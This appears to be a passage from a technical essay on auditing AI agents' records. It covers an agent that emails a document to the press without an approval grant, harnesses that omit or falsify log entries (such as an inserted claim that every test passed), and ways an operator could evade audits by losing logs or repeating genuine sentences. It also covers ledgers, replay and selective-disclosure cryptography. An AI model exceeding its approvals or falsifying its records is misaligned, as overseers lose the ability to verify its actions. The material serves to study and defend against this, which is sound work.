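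State B adds records of email tx-19, which the agent sent on 4 March. The agent's log names grant g-5531. According to the authorization server's log, Alvarez approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment hash. The gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15 and computed a matching hash from the file itself. The grant's signature is valid, and the grant was in force at the time. Three separately written records agree, so this email met P-7. The March claim holds only if every other email in scope also met P-7.

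State C concerns tx-23, the email to the press address. The agent's log contains the confirmation from Alvarez's account but no reference to a grant. The gateway logged the delivery with a hash that matches the agent's entry. The server's log is complete for the period in which the server could have issued a grant, and it contains no grant that covers this email. The email violated P-7, and the records contradict the March claim.

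Under P-7, the confirmation in the chat window cannot substitute for a grant that names this recipient and this file. The verdict does not establish who is legally responsible for the email.

For tx-31, an email in state D, the agent's log has neither a grant nor a correlation identifier. The server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. Like tx-23, tx-31 has no surviving grant, but the lost log may have contained one, so reporting a violation would be an error. The auditor classifies the email as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

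In state E, the agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain, but it lists only three outside emails with attachments, and the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the harness did not log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for this email, so the email violates P-7 if the agent sent it. The auditor cannot tell whether the claim covers the email until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that connected, shows who or what sent it.

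### Why one exception is enough

The email to the press contradicts the claim even though tx-31 and the fourth email are unresolved. The claim covers every email in scope, so one violation makes it false, whatever the auditor later learns about the other emails.

Zhao and colleagues prove this by considering every history of March that fits the records. They assume that the gateway and the authorization server accurately record what passes through them, that the agent's team cannot alter those records, and that the team may omit actions from its own log but never invents any. Under these assumptions, the agent sent the email in every such history. The claim is also false in every such history, because the grant log is complete and contains no grant that covered the email.

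The finding on tx-23 depends on the assumption that the agent's log contains no invented actions, such as those a faulty harness might record. The gateway identifies only the account, which people may also use, so the agent's own log entry is needed to establish that the agent sent tx-23. The fourth email has no such entry. Neither email has a grant, but only tx-23 contradicts the claim, because someone other than the agent may have sent the fourth.

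The completeness of the grant log is just as important. If the server had lost an hour of its log on 6 March, the email to the press would be undecidable, like tx-31. An operator could therefore avoid a finding by losing the relevant log, which is one reason to report lost records separately. Supporting the claim takes more evidence than contradicting it, because the auditor must also rule out emails that nobody recorded.

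### Replaying an agent's evidence

Another person can check an auditor's reconstruction of an action by *replaying* the run. "Replay" can mean either having a program recheck the saved records without running the agent, or running the agent again and comparing the results.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on agents that answer questions and cite documents. An agent might write that a lease ends in June and cite a contract. Even if the citation is genuine and the log of the agent's steps is intact, the sentence may come from a different run, or the citation may refer to a different version of the contract. The paper's receipt therefore links the exact sentence, the cited passage, the version of the document, the agent's access to it, and the ordered steps that led to the answer.

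Tests of the receipt swapped one part of a valid record at a time, for example by attaching a receipt from one run to another. Across ten kinds of substitution, with 128 trials of each, the checker detected 1,275 of the 1,280 changes. It wrongly rejected 0.3% of valid receipts. When a claim was moved from one record to another, checking the full receipt detected 99.2% of the changes, while checking a citation and a separate log that shared only a run number detected 22.7%. For the March emails, a shared correlation identifier is therefore useful for finding records but does not establish that their contents belong together. The auditor also has to compare the recipient and the attachment.

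A receipt can pass every check while its claim is false. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues wrote 16 claims that the cited passage did not support but that reused enough of its words to satisfy a simple word-matching rule. The checker accepted all 16. One such claim might be that the lease ends before June when, under the contract, it ends after June.

They then replayed 7,650 runs from each of four versions of an agent that issued receipts. In a *bundle replay*, a fresh program reloads the saved records and recomputes the hashes without calling the model. This failed for 10 of the 30,600 runs. In an *execution rerun*, the agent performs the task again, and a program compares the new steps with the old ones. Another 46 runs failed here: 22 because of the tools or their environment, 17 because of the model or the agent's decisions, and 7 for other reasons. On average, a bundle replay took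 1.31 milliseconds and an execution rerun took 16.88 seconds.

Both procedures assume that the program recorded the run accurately, since replaying false records gives the same false account. The reruns also took place under favourable conditions, with the model, instructions, tools and documents frozen. Even so, the failure rate is surprisingly low for a system that includes a language model. Outsiders cannot easily check that rate, because the public package contains only one case they can run from start to finish, and that case has two events.

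### When the model or a service has changed

Other work suggests that reruns are much less repeatable. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on invented financial tasks. One agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, handled each of 50 data problems three times. It reached the same recorded decision all three times for 84% of the problems, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. The 84% may overstate the agreement, because the program recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not read a decision in the agent's answer.

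In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one also called a tool to alert a person. An auditor who reran the agent and compared only the final decision would miss that difference. A rerun could also mislead the auditor about whether the agent had alerted anyone on the day.

Such differences have several causes. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) notes that a model's output can vary even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, that tools read data that has since changed, and that retries alter how often a step runs. Providers also update the models they host. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) treats running an agent again after such a change as a new experiment, not a reproduction.

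An auditor can avoid the problem by replaying saved responses. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each model response under a hash of the whole request, including the instructions and available tools. During a replay, a request with the same hash gets the stored response instead of a new model call. The system handles tool responses similarly. An auditor can therefore follow the run of 6 March and see what the harness did with each response, even if the provider has withdrawn the model. If the harness now produces a different request, there may be no stored response for it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder stops this kind of replay with an error when it diverges from the record.

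Other information may be impossible to recover. If someone edited a contract after the agent quoted it, an auditor can use the saved hash to identify the right version but not to recreate it, so the firm needs to have kept a copy. Some providers disclose only a version name for a hosted model. Hu and colleagues record that name with the date, but this does not let an auditor obtain the same model later. Replay also cannot recover an outside service's private state, such as the contents of its database at the time, unless the service's response included it.

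These losses matter less if the question is about an effect. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that tracing a result requires an unbroken link from the input, through the evidence and the final check, to the result that the process accepted, but not an identical run of the model. An auditor can therefore use the gateway's entry and the grant log to determine whether the email to the press complied with P-7, whether or not the model would send it again.

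Replay can also help determine whether a stricter check would have stopped the email. Chawla and Koul's system can return the recorded model response and then run a new version of the email tool on it. They tried this on six small invented incidents, including an email to too many people and a payment to the wrong account. In all six, the original tool failed the test and a version with a suitable check passed. Replaying the recorded tool result as well could not distinguish the two versions, because neither version ran.

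Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, checks and tests together and used fixed responses in place of the model, so their results show that the method works but not how often it would work on real failures. Their system can miss a change in the order of steps if each step still occurs the same number of times. An auditor who uses this method on the March email should connect the tool to a test server, because a live run could send the document to the press again.

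## What happens when records are missing, incomplete or false

Replaying a run cannot correct a log that was wrong when the harness wrote it. Signatures and hash chains protect a log's *integrity*, which means nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them. *Completeness* is a separate property, which means the log contains every event in scope. A log with both properties can still be false, for example if the harness recorded a failed test as a pass.

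Suppose an agent sends three emails and its harness logs only two. The harness can sign and chain both entries and give the latest hash to an outsider as a *checkpoint*. This would expose later edits, but the log would still pass every check without the third email.

### The same-records lemma

Zhao and colleagues prove that no amount of checking can make up for a missing record of this kind. Their model keeps the assumptions behind the verdict on the March emails: the *audited party*, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never invents any, and *independent writers* such as the mail gateway keep accurate records that it cannot alter. The model adds two more:

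- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind in its period.

A *world* is a possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A rule for reaching verdicts is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. Suppose a sound rule reads the same records in two worlds, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. The lemma is that the rule must return "undecidable" in both.

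If the same records could exist whether the claim is true or false, a rule that reads them must return the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it is true, which leaves only "undecidable".

In the example, suppose a policy requires a grant for every email, and only the unlogged email lacked one. If the agent had sent only the two emails with grants, its log would be identical, so an auditor who reads only that log cannot tell whether the agent violated the policy. The gateway's log would list the third email only if the agent had sent it.

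An agent's own log can never support a claim about everything the agent did. Even if the claim is true, a violation that the harness left out would have made it false without changing the log. The same is true of an auditor's independent records if a violation could happen without changing them. For instance, a complete gateway log would not help if the agent could also upload documents through a web browser.

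Approval records can also be incomplete. Suppose a person must approve both the recipient and the attachment, but the authorization server records only the recipient. The records would be the same if nobody had approved the attachment, so the auditor cannot establish that someone did, even if the agent's own log contains a confirmation.

Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints do not change this result if they cover only the entries that the audited party submits. Leaving out an email changes none of those entries, so the signatures and checkpoints are valid in both worlds.

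The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is generous. Dropping it would only add possible worlds, so these limits on supporting a claim would remain. Some findings of violation, however, such as the one about the email to the press, would be weaker.

### What harnesses leave out

The lemma shows what an auditor cannot conclude from a harness's log, but not how often real logs have gaps. *HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for programming, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log written by their own software, and one of these logs had a checksum computed by that same software. The other thirteen kept nothing comparable.

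A language model did the search and had to quote the file and line behind every verdict. A model from another company also found no such record in any of the sixteen products. Human annotators checked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The sample excludes products without public source code, such as Claude Code, so the audit does not show what those products record.

Dai and colleagues then tested whether a hash chain would catch a harness that wrote false records. They added a chain to aider, a programming harness, and changed aider's code to falsify the record during the run. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph in which the model supposedly reported that every test had passed. The chain was valid in all 28 runs because aider had hashed the false record.

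SWE-agent, another programming harness, left gaps in its records without any interference. If the model sends more than one tool call in a reply, or uses an argument that SWE-agent does not allow, the harness rejects the reply and asks for another. It saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked at least one call that the model had made. Across all runs, 37 of 412 calls were missing, and Dai and colleagues could not explain two of them.

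SWE-agent did not run the calls it rejected, so these gaps mostly affect the record of what the agent attempted, not the effects of its actions. They would matter little to an auditor who only needs to know which files changed. But an auditor who wants to know whether an agent tried something forbidden before finding an acceptable alternative could miss the first attempt.

The number of gaps also depended on the model. Under a single counting method, SWE-agent's records were misleading in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. A firm could therefore make its log less complete by switching models, even if it kept the same harness. Across all the harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records were misleading, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

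### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether an experienced reader could spot a false record from its internal inconsistencies. They ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software faults. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs.

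Three language models read the records. For each run, they had to list the agent's steps, name the fault it was addressing and quote their evidence. They also received the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes, both from outside the harness. Groups of human volunteers did parts of the same work.

To test whether readers notice false records, the researchers also copied 115 records and made one change to each copy. They removed a passage, rewrote one or added one that never occurred. No model saw an original and its altered copy in the same session.

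| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged an altered copy | Flagged an unaltered record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Human volunteers, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records helped the models explain a run. No model named the fault in more than 17% of runs when it had only the final code. With just the two outside items, Claude named it in 64% and DeepSeek in 39%.

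The models were much worse at judging how well the evidence supported their answers. Dai and colleagues counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words, even if the harness had recorded it. Gemini classed 96% of its quotations as corroborated, but only 41% met this lenient standard. For DeepSeek the figures were 94% and 48%, and for Claude 87% and 69%. An auditor who uses a model to summarise a log should therefore check the origin of each quotation separately.

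Gemini detected 85% of altered records, but it also raised many false alarms. If an auditor had 1,000 records, 100 of them altered, then at the rates in the table Gemini would flag 85 altered records and about 375 unaltered ones. Claude would flag 49 altered records and about 47 unaltered ones, so nearly half of its warnings would be false and it would miss 51 alterations.

These rates apply to careful alterations, and clumsier ones might be easier to spot. The researchers repaired their editing script five times, until another session of Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy.

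Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude labeled 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek labeled 8 of the 14 incomplete records as unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 faithful ones. Both did better with the invented paragraph about passing tests, which Claude detected in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11.

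### Comparing two records of the same run

An auditor can compare the harness's log with a record kept by a *second writer*, a party that neither the agent nor its harness controls. Dai and colleagues put a logging program between the harness and the model to copy every request and reply, and used a monitor on the agent's machine to record which programs ran and which files changed. They call the combined record a *ledger* and keep it outside the harness.

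A script splits both records into pieces, such as a passage of the model's text or the output of a tool, and compares them in both directions:

- A piece in the ledger but not in the harness's record is something the harness left out.
- A piece in the harness's record but not in the ledger is something the harness invented or changed.

For example, the ledger might contain "run the test" and "test failed", while the record contains "run the test" and "test passed". By comparing them in both directions, the script finds that "test failed" is missing from the record and "test passed" is missing from the ledger.

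The script needs a short set of rules for each harness's file format. It also needs exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes but never sends to or receives from the model. A common example is the output of the last tool call, because the run ends before the harness sends that output to the model.

Dai and colleagues tested the comparison under increasingly realistic conditions:

| Records | False or altered records detected | Honest records wrongly flagged |
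|---|---|---|
| Aider runs falsified as they happened | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude runs, with the unaltered originals available | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs in five formats, read one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with every exemption; 37 with those named beforehand |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on the other two harnesses, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

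The GPT-5.5 runs are the best evidence, because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the records existed. For the DeepSeek runs, they wrote some exemptions after reading the records, and these exemptions reduced the false alarms from 37 to 1. An auditor who applies the method to a new harness might also get many false alarms at first.

The zero in 84 refers to the search for invented or changed text. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the same 84 records, because SWE-agent had left out tool calls. A comparison that never flagged anything would also score zero, so the researchers checked each record against the ledger from a different task, and the script flagged every record.

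Finding no false alarms in 84 records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5% at 95% confidence, because at that rate a sample of 84 would still contain no false alarms about one time in twenty. A firm that checked 10,000 honest records could therefore face about 350 false alarms. The calculation treats the runs as independent, but they share fourteen tasks and three harnesses, so the real uncertainty is greater.

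The result for the last two harnesses depends on a correction. The researchers' scoring script, which they had finalized beforehand, detected only three of eight omissions from opencode's records because it misread the format of opencode's database. Once they decoded the database properly, the script detected all eight, which are included in the 52 in the table.

For now, the comparison has to be mechanical. In the Claude runs, giving the models the ledger along with the record changed the rate at which they named the fault by two percentage points or less. Dai and colleagues did not test whether the ledger would help a model find alterations.

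### What a second writer can miss

A harness that falsifies records can make undetected changes in the parts exempt from checking. The script missed two alterations in the 66 GPT-5.5 records, and one of them changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. The harness had never sent that output to the model, so the ledger held no copy of it.

To look for other weaknesses, the researchers gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one undetectable falsehood to each of 100 records. The script caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because it checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger, not how many times. A revised rule caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness, cline, where the original rule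 had flagged none.

A harness can also give the model false information. In another experiment, the researchers made a harness replace the output of a failed test with a pass before it reached either the model or the record. The copy of the model's messages contained the same false result, so it matched the record. The monitor on the machine had separately recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. Checking this code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no alarm in 14 runs without falsified output.

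An auditor therefore needs a second record, written by a separate system where the action takes effect. If a harness falsely told the model that a person had approved an email, a copy of the messages between the harness and the model would repeat the falsehood, but the authorization server's log would show that no grant existed. A receipt signed by the service that received the action could also serve as a second record, if the operator does not control that service.

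Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs the ledger is honest. A firm that runs both the agent and the ledger could rewrite both. To test a safeguard, they retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the three-harness GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the other two harnesses, the provider returned only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316. Even a full set would show only what the model received and returned, not what happened to an email afterwards.

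A second record also duplicates any sensitive data in the first. The ledger in these tests held the full text of the model's messages. The script searches them for short passages, which it could not do if the ledger kept only a hash of each message. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. This is easier at a mail gateway, where the account, recipient, attachment hash and time may be enough.

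The tests covered programming tasks of at most seven minutes. They show that comparing two records can expose missing or invented entries in a harness's log, but they do not measure how well this comparison would work for payments or emails.

### Is any record complete by construction?

Some designs aim to prevent gaps. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes that one component, the reasoning plane, decide what an agent may do at each step. Four layers of a firm's existing infrastructure then carry out the decision: network, identity, endpoint (the machine or service where the agent runs) and data. Each layer adds a signed report to a single evidence record.

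Tallam calls these records "complete by construction" because the architecture produces one for every decision, without relying on developers to remember to log it. This is an advantage over separate logs that an auditor has to match later. But the records cover every action only under certain conditions.

In Tallam's design, the harness has to submit every proposed action to the reasoning plane, which can intervene at the points the agent's software provides. If a harness rejected a reply before reaching one of those points, as SWE-agent might, the reasoning plane would make no decision and there would be no evidence record.

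The agent must also have no other way to act. Tallam's central guarantees apply only to actions "realized through the architecture", not to a document the agent sends through another connection. A strict network layer could block such connections. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a private network whose only exit was the logging program, and no outside connection succeeded in the 84 runs on the first three harnesses. With this setup, an auditor has good reason to treat the log of model calls as complete.

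The record's completeness also depends on who controls the reasoning plane. Tallam assumes that no attacker has compromised it. If the team that runs the agent also runs the reasoning plane, the plane's records are the audited party's own under Zhao and colleagues' model, no matter how well the plane signs them. Reports from the network or data layer could count as independent if another team runs those layers and the agent's team cannot alter their logs.

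Finally, a complete record requires the layers to finish their reports. By default, an action does not proceed if a required layer fails, but for less sensitive actions Tallam allows some layers to respond afterwards and reverse the action if necessary. A crash between the action and those responses could leave the action's effect in place with an incomplete record.

When these conditions hold, an auditor can use the architecture's records to support a claim about every action. Otherwise, the same-records lemma still applies, because the agent could have done something that changed none of the records. Tallam has tested the decision-making component but leaves a full test with a working agent to future work.

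Tallam also argues that an auditor with only some of the records can estimate an outer limit on what the agent did. The estimate must include every action the agent took, and it should narrow as more records become available. In tests on 1,000 synthetic workflows, the estimate always included every true action. Tallam also reports that the estimate never shrank as records were added, which is hard to interpret because the definition requires it to narrow. An auditor can rely on such an estimate only for actions that went through the architecture.

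### Lost logs, outside vendors and shared accounts

A complete log may no longer exist by the time someone asks for it. Suppose a mail gateway keeps its log for 90 days, an authorization server keeps its own for a year, and a client complains after six months. The auditor can still look up grants but can no longer rule out unrecorded emails, and so can't support a claim that every email had approval.

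If the log of grants were kept for less time than the log of emails, the auditor could find the email but could not show that it lacked a grant. Showing this requires both logs for the same period, so the auditor can do it only for as long as the log with the shorter retention period is kept. A firm that makes such claims should choose the two retention periods together.

Deleting old entries from a hash chain can also make the remaining ones harder to verify. Tallam suggests keeping the Merkle roots and the proofs that the deleted entries belonged to the log. These would help an auditor verify a copy of a deleted entry if one is held elsewhere, but if no copy survives, they could not restore details such as the recipient of an email.

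When a firm's agent hands part of a task to a vendor's service, the firm's log may end at the handover. Each of Tallam's evidence records includes identifiers for the records before and after it, so an auditor can tell which record is missing and ask the vendor for it. The auditor should list that record as missing and not treat the gap as evidence that nothing happened. An auditor can't use the identifiers to find an action the vendor never recorded. A firm can reduce this risk by agreeing in the contract what the vendor will log, how long it will keep the log and who may inspect it.

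When an account is shared, the log records an action but not which person or program took it, as with the fourth email in the March case. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the gateway also record which program connected. This would help with future emails but could not identify the sender of an old one.

The first version of Dai and colleagues' ledger had the same weakness. Its two writers shared one database account, and the harness inherited the login details, so it could have added entries under the independent monitor's name, although none of the five harnesses did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave each writer its own account and made the database reject entries under the other's name.

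If no usable log survives, the agents' text may still hold some evidence. A technique called implicit execution tracing is meant to identify which agent wrote each passage without a log. That could help when several agents drafted an email together, but an auditor who knew who wrote the text still wouldn't know from that who approved the email or whether the gateway delivered it.

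## How chosen fields can be revealed and the rest kept hidden

To look for a grant that matches the email to the press, an auditor needs the email's recipient, its time and the attachment's hash. Suppose the firm's record of that email has 16 fields, and one holds the amount, 4,150.00, of a settlement offer in the attached document. The auditor doesn't need the amount, and the client wants it kept private. If the firm deleted it, the signature on the record would no longer match, and the auditor couldn't rule out other changes. With *selective disclosure*, the firm reveals chosen fields in a form that the auditor can check against the original record, and keeps the rest hidden.

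### Why a plain hash is too weak

The firm could replace the amount with its SHA-256 hash when it writes the record, but someone could recover the amount by guessing, as with an email address. There are a million possible amounts from 0.01 to 10,000.00, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in about a second.

A reader can work out a hidden yes-or-no answer in at most two guesses. They can likewise guess a short tool input, such as a payment instruction, from Farley's optional hash of it. The receipt also gives the input's exact length in bytes, which rules out many guesses.

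### Commitments and openings

To prevent guessing, the firm adds a *salt*, a long random number that it keeps secret, and hashes it together with the field:

C = SHA-256(field name, salt, value)

C is a *commitment*. The firm puts it in the record in place of the amount, signs the record and stores the amount and the salt elsewhere. If an auditor later has grounds to see the amount, the firm hands over an *opening*, which consists of the amount and its salt. The auditor then:

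1. combines the name "amount", the salt and the value 4,150.00 in the agreed format;
2. computes the SHA-256 hash of the result;
3. compares it with C in the signed record.

If the firm claimed that the amount was 4,160.00, the hashes would differ. To pass the check with a false amount, the firm would need another salt and amount with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find them.

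The salt makes guessing a hidden value impractical because the auditor would have to guess the salt too. The shortest salt that Farley allows is 16 bytes, which gives 2^128 possible values. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all with a single guessed amount would take about 10^19 years.

Each field needs its own salt. If the amount and the recipient shared a salt, the firm would reveal that salt when it opened the recipient, and the auditor could then find the amount in a second. The hash should also include the field's name, so that the firm can't present the commitment to one address, such as the sender's, as the commitment to another.

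A commitment, like a signature, fixes a value without showing that the value was true. It constrains the firm only once an outsider holds the record or a checkpoint that covers it. If the firm refuses to open a commitment or has lost the salt, the auditor can still see that the field exists and cite that field as the reason the verdict is undecidable.

### A tree of fields

Farley's draft arranges the commitments in a Merkle tree and puts only the root in the signed receipt. A program first sorts the fields by name. Suppose the 16 fields of the email record are, in order, account, agent, amount, approval, attachment, client, gateway, grant, message, policy, recipient, result, session, subject, time and tool.

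The recipient is the eleventh. To reveal it, the firm gives the auditor its name, value and salt, its position, the number of fields and four sibling hashes. The auditor hashes the recipient and works up to the root:

| Step | The auditor starts with | The firm supplies | The new hash covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hash of field 11 | The hash of field 12 | Fields 11–12 |
| 2 | The hash of fields 11–12 | The hash of fields 9–10 | Fields 9–12 |
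| 3 | The hash of fields 9–12 | The hash of fields 13–16 | Fields 9–16 |
| 4 | The hash of fields 9–16 | The hash of fields 1–8 | All 16 fields |

If the last hash equals the root in the signed receipt, the recipient field is genuine. The four sibling hashes take up 128 bytes, whereas the hashes of all 15 hidden fields would take up 480.

The auditor's software has to follow the draft's rule for trees whose size is not a power of two. With five fields, the proof for the last field contains a single hash. Software that pads the tree to eight fields would require three hashes and reject a genuine record.

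The tree hides the names and lengths of the other fields, but the auditor can tell from the position of "recipient" that ten of the hidden names come before it in the alphabet. If the firm includes an "approval" field only when a person has approved the email, "recipient" is eleventh in approved records and tenth in the others. Someone who knows the firm's usual fields could infer from the position alone that a person had approved this email.

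The stated number of fields is less reliable. The receipt contains the root but not the number of fields, so a firm could understate how many it is withholding. For the eleventh field, for example, the same four hashes pass the check whether the firm says there are 13, 14, 15 or 16 fields. The firm could not do this if the signed part of the receipt also included the number of fields or a list of their names.

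A genuine field can mislead when the firm hides another field that qualifies it. For example, a receipt might record that "authorization" was "satisfied" and list the firm's own software as the source. An auditor who saw only the first part might think someone outside the firm had confirmed it. Farley therefore requires an issuer to reveal or withhold each such piece of evidence as a whole.

The draft does not yet limit who may use an opening or for how long, and leaves those limits to a later revision. Anyone who receives an opening can therefore pass it on, and the next reader can verify it too. Two auditors who received different fields can also use the shared root to confirm that the fields belong to the same receipt, then combine them.

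The tree covers the fields of one receipt, so a firm could still hold back whole receipts. If the receipts form a hash chain, the auditor will notice a gap in the middle. Removing the latest receipts leaves no gap, and Farley considers these the ones an operator would most likely want to hide. To detect their removal, the auditor needs a checkpoint with a signed count of the receipts. Even then, the firm could show different auditors different versions of its history, which they would discover only by comparing the versions.

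### The SD-JWT standard

Farley advises implementers who don't need a tree to use SD-JWT instead. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines SD-JWT for a common kind of signed token that websites and apps use to pass on facts about a user. The IETF published it in November 2025 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track. It has been through public review and represents IETF consensus, neither of which is true of Farley's draft. This is a good reason for a firm to prefer SD-JWT if it expects outside auditors to check its records with their own software.

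An SD-JWT contains a list of salted hashes, one for each field that the holder may hide. To reveal the recipient field, the firm sends that field's salt, name and value with the token. The auditor hashes them and looks for the result in the signed list. The auditor doesn't need sibling hashes, but the token always carries the full list.

For 16 fields, SD-JWT's list takes 512 bytes before encoding. Farley's receipt takes 32 bytes for the root and 128 for each field the firm reveals with a separate proof, so SD-JWT is more compact if the firm reveals four or more fields.

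The length of the list shows roughly how many fields are hidden. An issuer can add decoy hashes to disguise the number, which protects privacy but makes it harder for an auditor to tell how much the firm is withholding. The signature and the list stay the same each time the firm presents a given token, so different auditors can tell that they were shown the same one. SD-JWT does not chain tokens together, so a missing token leaves no trace unless the firm also keeps the tokens in a log.

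### PCM's committed arguments

In PCM, the protocol for messages between agents, the signer stores a commitment to each tool call's arguments instead of the arguments themselves. Ghosh computes it in two steps:

h = SHA-256(tool name, all arguments)

C = HMAC(salt, h)

Basu's tool receipts also use HMAC, a keyed hash. Here the key is a fresh 32-byte salt. Because one commitment covers all of a call's arguments, the sender can choose which calls to open but not which arguments. If the firm opened the email call to show the press address, the auditor would also see the subject, the message and the amount.

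The signer gives the salt only to the run's own agent, because anyone with the salt could guess a short argument. An auditor who wants an opening must therefore get it from the side under audit. An opening cannot be taken back, and because the message's signature covers it, the receiver can prove to others which agent disclosed the arguments.

When the arguments are hidden, the receiver still learns the type and time of each disclosed record, the tool's name, the policy decision, the names of approvers, any hosts that an observer saw the agent contact, and the size of the whole log at that point.

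Ghosh measured message size and verification time for the complete protocol, not for the commitments alone. A message with one claim and its evidence had a median size of 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, depending on the type of claim, or 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof. Most of the extra size comes from the log records and their Merkle proofs. Two independent programs verified a message in a median of 0.80 and 1.22 milliseconds, respectively.

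The sender chooses which records to show, so PCM can't establish that something did not happen. As a partial remedy, Ghosh proposes that a later version have the sender include every record of its run from the event in question to the latest, in a hash chain that would expose any gap. This would add about a kilobyte per later record and reveal when the agent used each tool, although the arguments could stay hidden. An auditor would also have caught the ten outdated claims that PCM accepted in Ghosh's test.

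### A separate key for each event

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) hides whole events by encrypting them. The recorder stores each event's encrypted content outside the log and writes a short record in the log with an identifier, a sequence number, the tool's name, the time and a hash of the content. It groups these records into *epochs*, typically of 100 events, builds a Merkle tree for each epoch and publishes a hash derived from the tree's root on a blockchain, where the firm can't change it.

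The recorder derives the encryption keys in two steps:

epoch key = HKDF(master secret, epoch identifier)

event key = HKDF(epoch key, event identifier)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys from a secret. The same inputs always give the same key, but nobody can practically recover the secret from a key.

Suppose the email to the press is event 37 of an epoch. The firm gives the auditor the event's key, its encrypted content, its event record and a proof of seven hashes. The auditor decrypts the content, checks that its hash matches the one in the event record, and uses the proof to check the record against the published value. The key for event 37 doesn't help the auditor decrypt event 38.

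Anyone with the epoch key can bypass this protection. Event identifiers are not secret, so that person can put each one into the second formula and compute all 100 event keys. If a court ordered the firm to surrender the epoch key, the firm would expose everything the agent did in the epoch, including work for other clients. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit and claim selective disclosure only for audits where the operator cooperates by handing over individual event keys.

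If each epoch held ten events instead of 100, a surrendered key would expose only those ten, but the firm would have to publish ten times as often. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this would raise the cost on a low-fee blockchain from $2.30 to $22.95 per 100,000 events. Anyone who obtained the master secret could still read every epoch.

An event key decrypts the whole event, including the tool's arguments, the approval and the result. Even without a key, an auditor can see which tools the agent used and when, and probably the approximate size of each event, since encryption doesn't usually hide length. The paper mentions no salt in the content hash. If a recorder adds none, someone who knew everything in an event except the amount could recover it by checking guesses against the hash.

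This design can show that the firm has not held back a recorded event. The firm hands over all 100 event records without their keys, and the auditor recomputes the epoch's published value from them. If a record were missing, the result would not match. The auditor would learn the tools and times of all 100 events but the contents of only those that the firm opened. The check would not detect an event that never reached the recorder, a problem that Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude from their goals.

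In tests on simulated agent activity, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The timed configurations do not list encryption as a step, so these figures may leave out the time and storage that selective disclosure adds.

### Erasing the content and keeping the chain

Derived keys make it difficult to erase a single event. If the firm deletes the key for event 37, it can compute the same key again from the epoch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say the firm has to destroy the epoch key or replace the way it is stored. Destroying the epoch key would also make the other 99 events unreadable. The erasure is still incomplete while the firm keeps both the master secret and the encrypted content, because it can compute the epoch key again from that secret.

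Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, erases the encrypted content itself. aiAuthZ is a gateway that decides whether an agent may make a tool call and records each decision in a hash chain. When the retention period ends, it empties the encrypted fields but never deletes the row:

| Part of the row | After erasure | Does the row's hash cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number and previous row's hash | Unchanged | Yes |
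| Decision | Unchanged | Yes |
| Hash of the content | Unchanged | Yes |
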